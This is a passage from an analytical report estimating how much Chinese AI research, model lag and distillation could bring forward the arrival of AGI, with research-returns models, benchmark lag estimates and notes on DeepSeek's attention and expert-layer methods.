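There is no good estimate of λ for frontier AI, and the closest available one comes from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They measured progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well, and effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Their best estimate of λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and their result implies a φ of about 0.52. With that λ, 20% more effort would make progress about 7% faster.

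Erdil and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the chess result. Developers may run more tests when they see the program improving quickly, in which case progress also drives effort, and the researchers found no way to correct for this. They had much less data for other areas of software. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, they had only a single overall rate of progress for each field, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions they started with. Their central estimates were 1.4 and 1.5, but the 90% ranges ran from below 0.3 to above 6.

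Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy and could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily after 1948, so the effect of effort is very hard to separate from that of earlier discoveries. They calculate that the 67 years of data contain about as much information on this point as three independent observations would.

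Frontier AI has the same problem. Effort and efficiency have grown quickly and together, so their growth rates can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. Cunningham and colleagues put that ratio at about 1, which is consistent with many values of λ.

A value of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, somewhat above the chess estimate and well below the value of 1 that economists often assume for convenience. Most of the AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 expected little benefit from $100 billion a year of funding, which implies a value close to zero.

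Chess may also understate how much separate AI companies duplicate each other's work. Stockfish's developers work in the open and can check whether somebody has already tried an idea. A team in Beijing may spend months on a method that a team in San Francisco rejected the year before without telling anyone. But teams with different chips and budgets have reasons to try different things, which reduces duplication.

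### If AGI is five years away

Suppose that the world would reach AGI in exactly five years without China, that China now adds a constant 20% to effective world effort, and that λ is 0.5.

If effort elsewhere stays constant, research goes faster by a factor of 1.2^0.5, or 1.095. Work that would have taken 60 months then takes 54.8, so AGI arrives 5.2 months sooner.

The calculation does not use φ, which may seem odd. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation by moving everything to do with A to one side:

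A^(−φ) dA = E^λ dt

Adding up both sides of the equation from today's methods to those AGI needs gives the total work required on the left and the work researchers do on the right. A different φ would otherwise change the total, but assuming that the work takes five years without China fixes it, so φ doesn't affect the months saved.

In reality effort is growing fast. Suppose that it doubles every year and that China's effort doubles too, so that its addition stays at 20%. Researchers then do a large part of the work near the end, with about 36% of it in the final year. The saving comes out of this busy last stretch and therefore takes less time off the calendar. If n is the growth rate of effort, the time to AGI in years is:

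ln[1 + (e^(5λn) − 1) / 1.2^λ] / (λn)

Doubling every year means that n is ln(2), or 0.693. The formula gives 4.79 years, a gain of 2.6 months.

The table gives the months saved for other values of λ and other growth rates.

| λ | Effort constant | Effort doubles yearly | Effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling for any λ | None | 3.2 | 2.0 |

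### Why there is a ceiling

When effort doubles every year, it grows by 20% in about 3.2 months. A world with the Chinese addition therefore has the same research effort today that a world without it would have 3.2 months from now, and it stays 3.2 months ahead for as long as the growth continues. It cannot reach AGI more than 3.2 months sooner. In general the ceiling, in years, is:

ln(1.2) / n

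λ drops out because duplication affects both worlds equally. If extra people mostly repeat each other's work, then China's 20% is worth less, but so is the 20% that the rest of the world would have added over the next 3.2 months. In the five-year case the gain is below the ceiling because the Chinese addition starts from nothing today. An addition that had been there for many years would have brought the date forward by nearly the full 3.2 months.

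Research effort has probably more than doubled each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples every year, based on estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and on the 3.3-fold yearly growth of the world's AI chips. At that rate, the ceiling is 2.0 months.

The 20% may also be too high. If China supplies 12% of the total effort, as AI Futures Project guesses it does for compute, it adds 13.6% to everyone else's. The speedup is then at most 2.2 months if effort doubles every year and 1.4 months if it triples.

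The gain would be much larger if everyone's spending growth slowed or if China's programme were far bigger. No company can triple its research effort every year for decades, and if growth fell to 20% a year, a 20% addition would bring AGI forward by up to a year. Extra Chinese effort would therefore shorten a forecast of AGI in 2050 by more than a forecast of AGI in 2028. If China matched the whole of the rest of the world's effort, it could bring AGI forward by up to a year with effort doubling every year, or by seven to eight months with effort tripling every year.

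These estimates assume that the leading developer can use what Chinese researchers find. If half of their work never reaches the leader, China in effect adds 10%, and the gain in the five-year case with yearly doubling falls from 2.6 months to 1.4. A one-year delay has about the same effect when effort doubles every year, because last year's Chinese research was half the size of this year's. How much of the work reaches the leader, and how soon, depends on publication and open models, which a later section covers.

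### Researchers without chips

The worked case adds 20% to every kind of research effort. China has many well-trained researchers but few advanced chips, so it would add proportionally more labor than computing power.

AI research uses a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The split at Chinese companies looks similar. They also cite another source's estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model.

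An input's share of spending roughly shows how much it matters, because a sensible company will keep spending on people until another dollar on salaries does no more good than another dollar on chips. If people account for a third of the cost, 20% more people with no extra chips add about 6% to effort. In the five-year case, with λ at 0.5 and yearly doubling, that brings AGI forward by about 0.9 months.

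Even this estimate could be too high, because it assumes that a laboratory can partly make up for missing chips with more people. If an idea is worth little until somebody tests it on a large cluster, extra people without extra chips would mostly be waiting for computing time. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried in an earlier paper to measure how easily people and chips can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

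A further difficulty is that some methods help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory without the compute for such runs will have trouble finding them. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that pretraining methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this gap may also exist because developers expected to have ever more compute and so found methods suited to large scale. If so, Chinese laboratories have a reason to look for methods that American ones have neglected, but those methods may be the least useful to developers with plenty of chips.

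Progress at the frontier also depends on training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold. With the returns to research they assume, a lasting 20% increase in effort eventually makes methods 20% more efficient, which equals less than a month of progress at that pace. So if American companies keep adding chips on their own schedule and China contributes only ideas, the maximum speedup falls from two months to less than one.

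### When AI does the research

AI systems already do part of the work at the leading companies, and this may soon matter more than how many researchers any country has. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

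If AI quadrupled research effort outside China but did nothing for Chinese laboratories, China's 20% addition would shrink to 5%. With effort tripling every year, that addition could bring AGI forward by at most about half a month. This is an extreme case, since Chinese researchers use AI too. But they may benefit less from it if their own best models are weaker and they cannot use the best American ones.

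Cunningham and colleagues model the research a company gets from AI as depending on how much compute it spends on running models and how capable those models are. They quote estimates that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index lets a chip produce 16% to 35% more research. At those rates, a laboratory whose model trailed by eight points, half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, would get roughly a third to an eleventh as much research from the same chip. The range is wide because the underlying estimates come from separate studies of older models. Still, if AI does most of the research, China's share of the effective research effort could be well below its share of the chips.

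Some researchers expect automated research to become self-sustaining. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been roughly 9% since the first coding agents came out, and think it is rising.

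The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues derive it by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort. When Erdil and colleagues tried this shortcut on the chess data, it overstated the returns to research about threefold. If the error were as large for AI, the threshold would be around 45%.

According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), each improvement in AI leads to larger ones in later generations if feedback from better AI outweighs the rising difficulty of research. A small Chinese contribution could then grow into a large lead in capability, but the lead in time would not grow with it. Suppose that progress depends only on how capable AI already is, and that a Chinese method puts the leading company one month ahead of where it would have been. The company will follow the same path one month early and reach AGI one month early, even though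 that last month may contain an enormous amount of progress. If some of the progress depends on chips that arrive on a fixed schedule, the gain will be less than a month.

### The value of trying something different

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so a hundred people refining large language models count the same as a hundred people trying something else. This simplification is sensible when everyone knows roughly how to reach the goal, but it works badly when nobody does.

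The economist Richard Nelson analysed this situation in a 1961 paper on running several research and development efforts in parallel. Early in a difficult project, engineers often cannot tell which design will work, and early work costs much less than full development. It can therefore make sense to pay several teams to try different designs and choose between them once there are some results. This apparent duplication may be a cheap way to avoid committing fully to the wrong design.

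A new approach adds less to the chance of reaching AGI when existing approaches are already likely to succeed. Suppose a new approach has a 10% chance of leading to AGI, independently of any others. If there are no others, it raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. If an existing approach has a 90% chance, the new one matters only in the 10% of cases where the existing one fails, so it adds one point.

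The chances also have to be independent. If there is something large language models cannot learn to do, ten laboratories training them will all run into the same obstacle. Most of China's well-known developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, follow broadly the same approach as the American companies. They may find different shortcuts, but they offer little protection against the approach itself failing.

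In the chess data, a new approach made Stockfish's efficiency jump in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network for judging positions. Erdil and colleagues had to use a statistical model that allowed for sudden jumps, because one with only smooth progress and small fluctuations could not explain the change. An average λ is little help in predicting who will produce the next jump, or when.

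### Chinese work outside large language models

The clearest Chinese example of a different approach is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which was founded with state backing in 2020 and openly aims at AGI. It does what it calls "small data, big task" research, which draws on the study of the brain and cognition in the hope that a machine can learn to do many things from little data, as people do. According to CSET, BIGAI has chosen not to compete in building very large language models.

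Zhu Songchun, a former researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, runs the institute, which has recruited some 30 leading scientists who trained at American and British universities. Zhu has told senior state bodies that the project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The comparison shows his ambition, but people who want state funding often make such comparisons, and it does not show that the government agrees. CSET considers the project credible because of Zhu's earlier work, his professional network and his openness to other methods. Those are good reasons to take the team seriously, but not evidence that the approach will work.

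China also has a wider field of brain-inspired AI, but the record of such projects is reason for caution. The China Brain Project's evolved networks did not lead to today's best systems, which came from a different line of research. Most other unusual approaches to AGI, in China and elsewhere, did not lead to them either.

The case for BIGAI is strongest if current methods stall for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues list this risk among the main reasons to doubt that AI progress will accelerate. They also suggest that automated researchers may be good at improving benchmark scores but poor at finding the breakthroughs that would let a model learn efficiently in an unfamiliar environment. BIGAI chose to work on learning from little data. Its chances of success may also depend less on access to the largest clusters, although a system that learns from little data may still need a lot of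 compute for long practice in simulated worlds.

An invented example gives an idea of what this could be worth. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that current methods stall well short of AGI. If they do, suppose there is a 5% chance that Chinese work outside large language models leads to AGI ten years before anyone else would have found another way. The expected gain is:

0.2 × 0.05 × 10 years = 0.1 years

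The overall expected gain is a little over a month. That is about the same as the more cautious estimates for the rest of China's added effort, but on a far smaller budget. If current methods stall, the expected gain is six months. The median forecast would hardly move, because in most cases current methods succeed and the alternative is never needed.

The ten-year figure is the most doubtful of these numbers. Universities and companies outside China also study how machines could learn from less data, and if large language models stopped improving, a lot of money and talent would move to the alternatives. If somebody else would have found the same answer two years later, the expected gain falls to about a week. But BIGAI could change the date without building AGI itself. If it convincingly showed that a machine can learn from little data, that would be enough for better-funded laboratories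 to take up the idea, and they could combine it with their existing large models.

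## How far Chinese models trail the frontier and whether China could arrive first

Chinese laboratories could also bring AGI forward by building it first, but they would have to overtake American laboratories. In 2026, some people said Chinese models had caught up with American ones, while others put them a few months or most of a year behind. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

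### How to measure a lag in months

Epoch AI measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from different benchmarks. Epoch's researchers estimate how hard each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise as models improve, then find the capability level that best explains each model's results. They can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, and doing well on a hard benchmark counts for more than doing well on an easy one. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

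For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which no American model scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The best American score was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so an average over a long period is more informative than the figure on a launch day.

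Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first outscored the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for the first five months of 2026. This is close to a comparison of China and America, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The open models were four months behind on average, if a model counts as having caught up when the difference in scores could plausibly be due to chance. The lag is six months if the model has to score strictly higher.

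These are all backward-looking lags. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts them with the forward-looking lag, the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose a Chinese model is 8 ECI points behind the best American model, and American models gain 24 points a year while Chinese models gain 16. American models were at the Chinese model's level four months ago, but Chinese models will need six months to reach the current American level, and by then American models will have moved further ahead.

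The forward-looking lag matters more for AGI, but estimating it requires a forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward-looking measure. In the same post, scaling01 extended recent trends to project that Moonshot and Zhipu would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April 2026 announcement, with uncertainty ranges running from about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

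### Public and private tests

Chinese models do better on public tests than on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of only about two months.

CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is:

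p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and placed DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI, a US government body, built PortBench and doesn't publish it, so no developer could train for it. CAISI might have reasons to find American companies ahead, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on a public science test, which makes a faulty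 set-up less likely.

Håvard Tveit Ihle, who designs AI benchmarks, found a similar split, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch also thinks its index may understate the gap for this reason. Developers everywhere tune their models to do well on famous benchmarks, but open-weight developers seem to do this more. Private tests are probably the better guide to AGI, which would have to handle problems nobody had prepared it for.

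### Estimates that cover only hacking

Some of the lowest estimates of the lag cover a single skill. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, but NDTV introduced them as a sign that Chinese models in general were catching up faster than before.

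Similarly, Epoch estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, but Tom's Hardware reported this as a gap in general intelligence.

A Chinese model's lag can differ by a couple of months depending on which abilities are measured. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from February 2026 on cyber tasks but only one from December 2025 overall. That put it about four months behind in cyber ability and six months behind overall.

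### Kimi K3 and the models nobody has released

The best case that China had nearly caught up was Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an invented coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site, for which Moonshot charged $11.91 and Anthropic $48.99. The test is useful for comparing prices, but it can't show which model is most capable because most of them completed the task.

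In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none was a serious mathematics test. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest American models, but it was still the best open-weight model at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

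Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which matter here because AGI will exist before anyone sells it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate, but counting unreleased models probably does increase the American lead.

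By December, most estimates of the general lag were close to Epoch's average from a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half months. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of the chip controls and American efforts to stop copying.

| Source | Models or period | What it measures | Lag in months |
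|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | General capability, China against the US | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability, open against closed models | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General capability, including private tests | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General capability, including a private test | About 6 |
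| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General capability, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Ihle | Public tests | Various | 4 to 6 |
| Ihle | Private tests | Various | 8 to 10 |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | General capability, public models | 6 to 7 |

Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in public models, and accounting for private tests and unreleased models could add a few months.

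### How a gap can be "effectively closed"

According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap between the US and China had effectively closed, with a remaining difference of 2.7% of a leaderboard score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

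These percentages are compatible with a lag of several months. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by 8 points on Epoch's index. That was 5% of the best American score, which was about 159, and it amounted to a lag of four to six months. The index rose by only 33 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so 8 points is about a quarter of the progress in those three years. At a constant pace, that would take about nine months, but progress has sped up, so developers now cover that distance in much less time.

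The percentage gap between two such scores also depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the same models would be 13% apart instead of 5%, with the same capabilities. A lag measured in months doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. On an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index. It is a good measure of a model's usefulness in everyday work, but it may miss weaknesses that would matter for AGI.

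### What distillation is

Chinese developers have managed this with far fewer chips than the Americans. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer sends questions to one model and uses the answers to train another. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Many companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

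On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The alleged targets were Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (dpa-AFX, 2026) describes large networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk queries and prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. That reasoning is valuable because a student model can learn from it how to work out an answer, as well as the answer itself. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

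China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), it also said that distillation was common worldwide, including in America, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Distillation being common would not contradict the agencies' account. The accused companies did not immediately respond to AP or Bloomberg, but Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese laboratories deny distilling American models.

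According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese distillation campaigns in February, including 13 million to a MiniMax campaign aimed at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. In September, it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Anthropic lobbies for stricter chip controls and action against distillation, so it has a stake in the policy debate. These disclosures do not show how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes.

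Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, thinks the answer for Kimi is not very much. She told DW that much of Kimi's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

### How much copying helps

The best available estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk describes the method. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that this gap alone should put China 13 months behind. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, leaving a lag of about 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch measured.

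The 13 months can be checked against the growth of effective compute, which Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions put at 12- to 15-fold a year. A developer with 16 times less of it would need this long to make up the difference:

ln(16) / ln(12) = 1.12 years, or ln(16) / ln(15) = 1.02 years

That is 12 to 13 months. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months for distillation is much less certain, because it is based on little besides experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

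Followers have other advantages too. ChinaTalk calls following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy training data for much less than the leader paid, and it already knows which methods work. It may also hear about new techniques at parties or employ spies. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without all these advantages of following the Americans.

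American developers are trying to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways round it. Much is still exposed in agentic coding, because customers have to be able to see which files the model edits and which commands it runs. A Chinese laboratory can copy those actions, check the resulting code by running tests, and continue training from there.

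### Why a follower may not overtake

If f is the fraction of the 13-month handicap that copying recovers, the lag is:

lag = (1 − f) × 13 months

IFP estimates that f, the share recovered by copying, is 0.5. If copying became easy enough to raise f to 0.9, the lag would fall to 1.3 months. Even perfect copying would only reduce the lag to zero, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. A Chinese laboratory would need some other advantage to get ahead.

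There is also evidence that followers are getting faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading laboratory jumped ahead and the others worked out how to do the same. With each new period, open models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model as they had in the period before. If that continues, the delay will become very short, but repeated halving would never put open models ahead.

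Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us." That would follow only if they did nothing else, but they also do original research and train their models further on problems with checkable answers, which can make a model surpass the one it was distilled from. A developer that learns from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok might combine the strengths of all four. An imitator only a month or two behind also needs a smaller discovery of its own to take the lead than one further behind.

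China would still have to make that discovery with about a sixteenth of the compute. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that China has a hidden advantage in data. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so both countries' laboratories start from largely the same text. Recent gains have come more from specialised training data, which Chinese laboratories still buy. A crash programme might not close the compute gap quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the American lead lasts to 2027 even if China pools almost all its chips and America barely pools any.

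Anthropic, which has strong reasons to stress the danger, describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In the worse one, China competes near the frontier but is still some way from overtaking it.

### How much earlier AGI would arrive

The effect on the date depends heavily on how one thinks the two countries' progress is related. A simple approach treats them as independent. Suppose that American developers have a constant chance of finding the way to AGI and would take ten years on average, while Chinese developers would take 40. Their chances per year add up:

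1/10 + 1/40 = 1/8

AGI arrives after eight years on average, two years sooner than it would without China. China gets there first in 20% of cases, and in those cases its entry brings AGI forward by ten years on average.

This assumption implies that if the Americans built AGI tomorrow, China would still need another 40 years on average, but competitors usually repeat a breakthrough within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Several laboratories also followed soon after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade others to put much more effort into it.

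A more realistic assumption is that the Chinese date is the American date plus a lag. If the lag is normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 years (about seven months) and a standard deviation of 0.5 years, China arrives first in about 11.5% of cases. These are the cases where the lag is negative, which is more than 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

The expected gain, in years, is:

s × h − m × p

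Here m is the mean lag, s is the standard deviation, p is the chance that China is first, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at m/s. With these numbers:

0.5 × 0.194 − 0.6 × 0.115 = 0.028 years

China's own programme brings AGI forward by about ten days on average. China arrives first in 11.5% of cases, by an average of about three months, and in the other 88.5% its programme doesn't change the date. The result doesn't depend on whether AGI is three years away or thirty, as long as the lag stays the same.

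The standard deviation is the least certain number here. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models always trailed the frontier, by a measured four to 14 months. This suggests a narrower spread, but three years cover only a few generations of models, and the final steps to AGI may be less predictable than past ones. The table shows how the answer changes with the standard deviation.

| Mean lag | Standard deviation | Chance that China is first | Expected gain |
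|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 25% | 28 days |
| 7.2 months | 6 months | 11.5% | 10 days |
| 9 months | 6 months | 7% | 5 days |
| 13 months | 6 months | 1.5% | 1 day |
| 7.2 months | 12 months | 27% | 62 days |

Doubling the uncertainty shortens the expected timeline more than cutting the mean lag from seven months to four, but even the largest of these reductions is only two months. With the central numbers, the possibility that China arrives first shortens the timeline by less than the one to three months that extra Chinese research effort might save.

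### What could put China first

A bell curve gives very large leads almost no probability, but a Chinese breakthrough could produce one. If there were a 2% chance that a new method put China two years ahead, that alone would bring the expected date forward by about 15 days, more than the entire central estimate. But a two-year lead would require China to keep the method secret, or other laboratories to be unable to use it. Chinese companies usually publish their best models, and American companies have the chips to scale up a good idea quickly, so they might well use a Chinese invention to reach AGI first.

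If China stole an American model's weights (its trained parameters), it would catch up immediately but would not gain a lead, and it would have to improve the model with fewer chips than the owners had. Stealing AGI itself would not make AGI arrive sooner, because it would already exist. Theft would be most valuable if the model was good at AI research but not yet AGI, especially if China used it less cautiously than its owners did.

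China could also overtake the United States if American companies stopped developing better models, though Chinese progress would probably slow without new American models to learn from. If only one American company stopped, the effect would be small, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar progress and a Chinese team would still have to pass the other one.

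## What other developers gain from Chinese methods and open models

A Chinese laboratory can bring AGI forward without overtaking anyone, by publishing a better method that the leading company can use with its much larger supply of chips. This shortens the timeline only if the laboratory publishes enough detail for others to repeat the work, the method also works for them, and the leading company does not already have something as good and adopts it.

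DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed technical reports along with their models, so outsiders can check how well their methods work. It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses those methods.

### Compressed attention memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Storing these lists avoids recalculating them, but the stored data grows with every token and limits how much long text a chip can process at once.

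DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one much shorter list for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation, which in simplified form is:

c = D × h

k = K × c and v = V × c

Here h is the model's internal description of a token, and c is the compressed version. The model stores c and a small record of the token's position, and can recover the keys k and values v from c. It learns the matrices D, K and V during training, so the compression tends to preserve whatever helps predict text.

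Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, compare the model with two others, from Alibaba and Meta.

| Model | Parameters | Attention memory per token | Training compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active | 70 KB | 250 billion operations |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72 billion | 328 KB | 394 billion operations |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 516 KB | 2,448 billion operations |

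For a 100,000-token document, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 gigabytes of this memory and Llama about 52. The models also differ in size and design, so compression doesn't explain the whole difference.

Researchers had already found ways to save memory by making parts of the model share keys and values. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) dates two of these methods to 2019 and 2023 and notes that they make models perform worse. It also describes a way for developers to add MLA to existing models instead of training new ones from scratch.

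MLA mainly makes models cheaper to run. This also helps research, because some methods require a model to generate enormous numbers of answers during training.

### Sparse expert layers

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight experts for each token, and one shared expert handles every token.

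This idea is also older than DeepSeek. Google researchers published important versions of it in 2017 and 2021. DeepSeek made the experts smaller, added the shared ones and found a better way to balance the work between them. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually discouraged this imbalance with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

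As the table shows, DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as much training compute per token as Llama 3.1. *Dion* (2025), a paper on training methods, reports that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion, so DeepSeek's whole run also took roughly a tenth of the compute. However, Llama 3.1 is a dense model, and DeepSeek-V3's advantage over another sparse model would be smaller.

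### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

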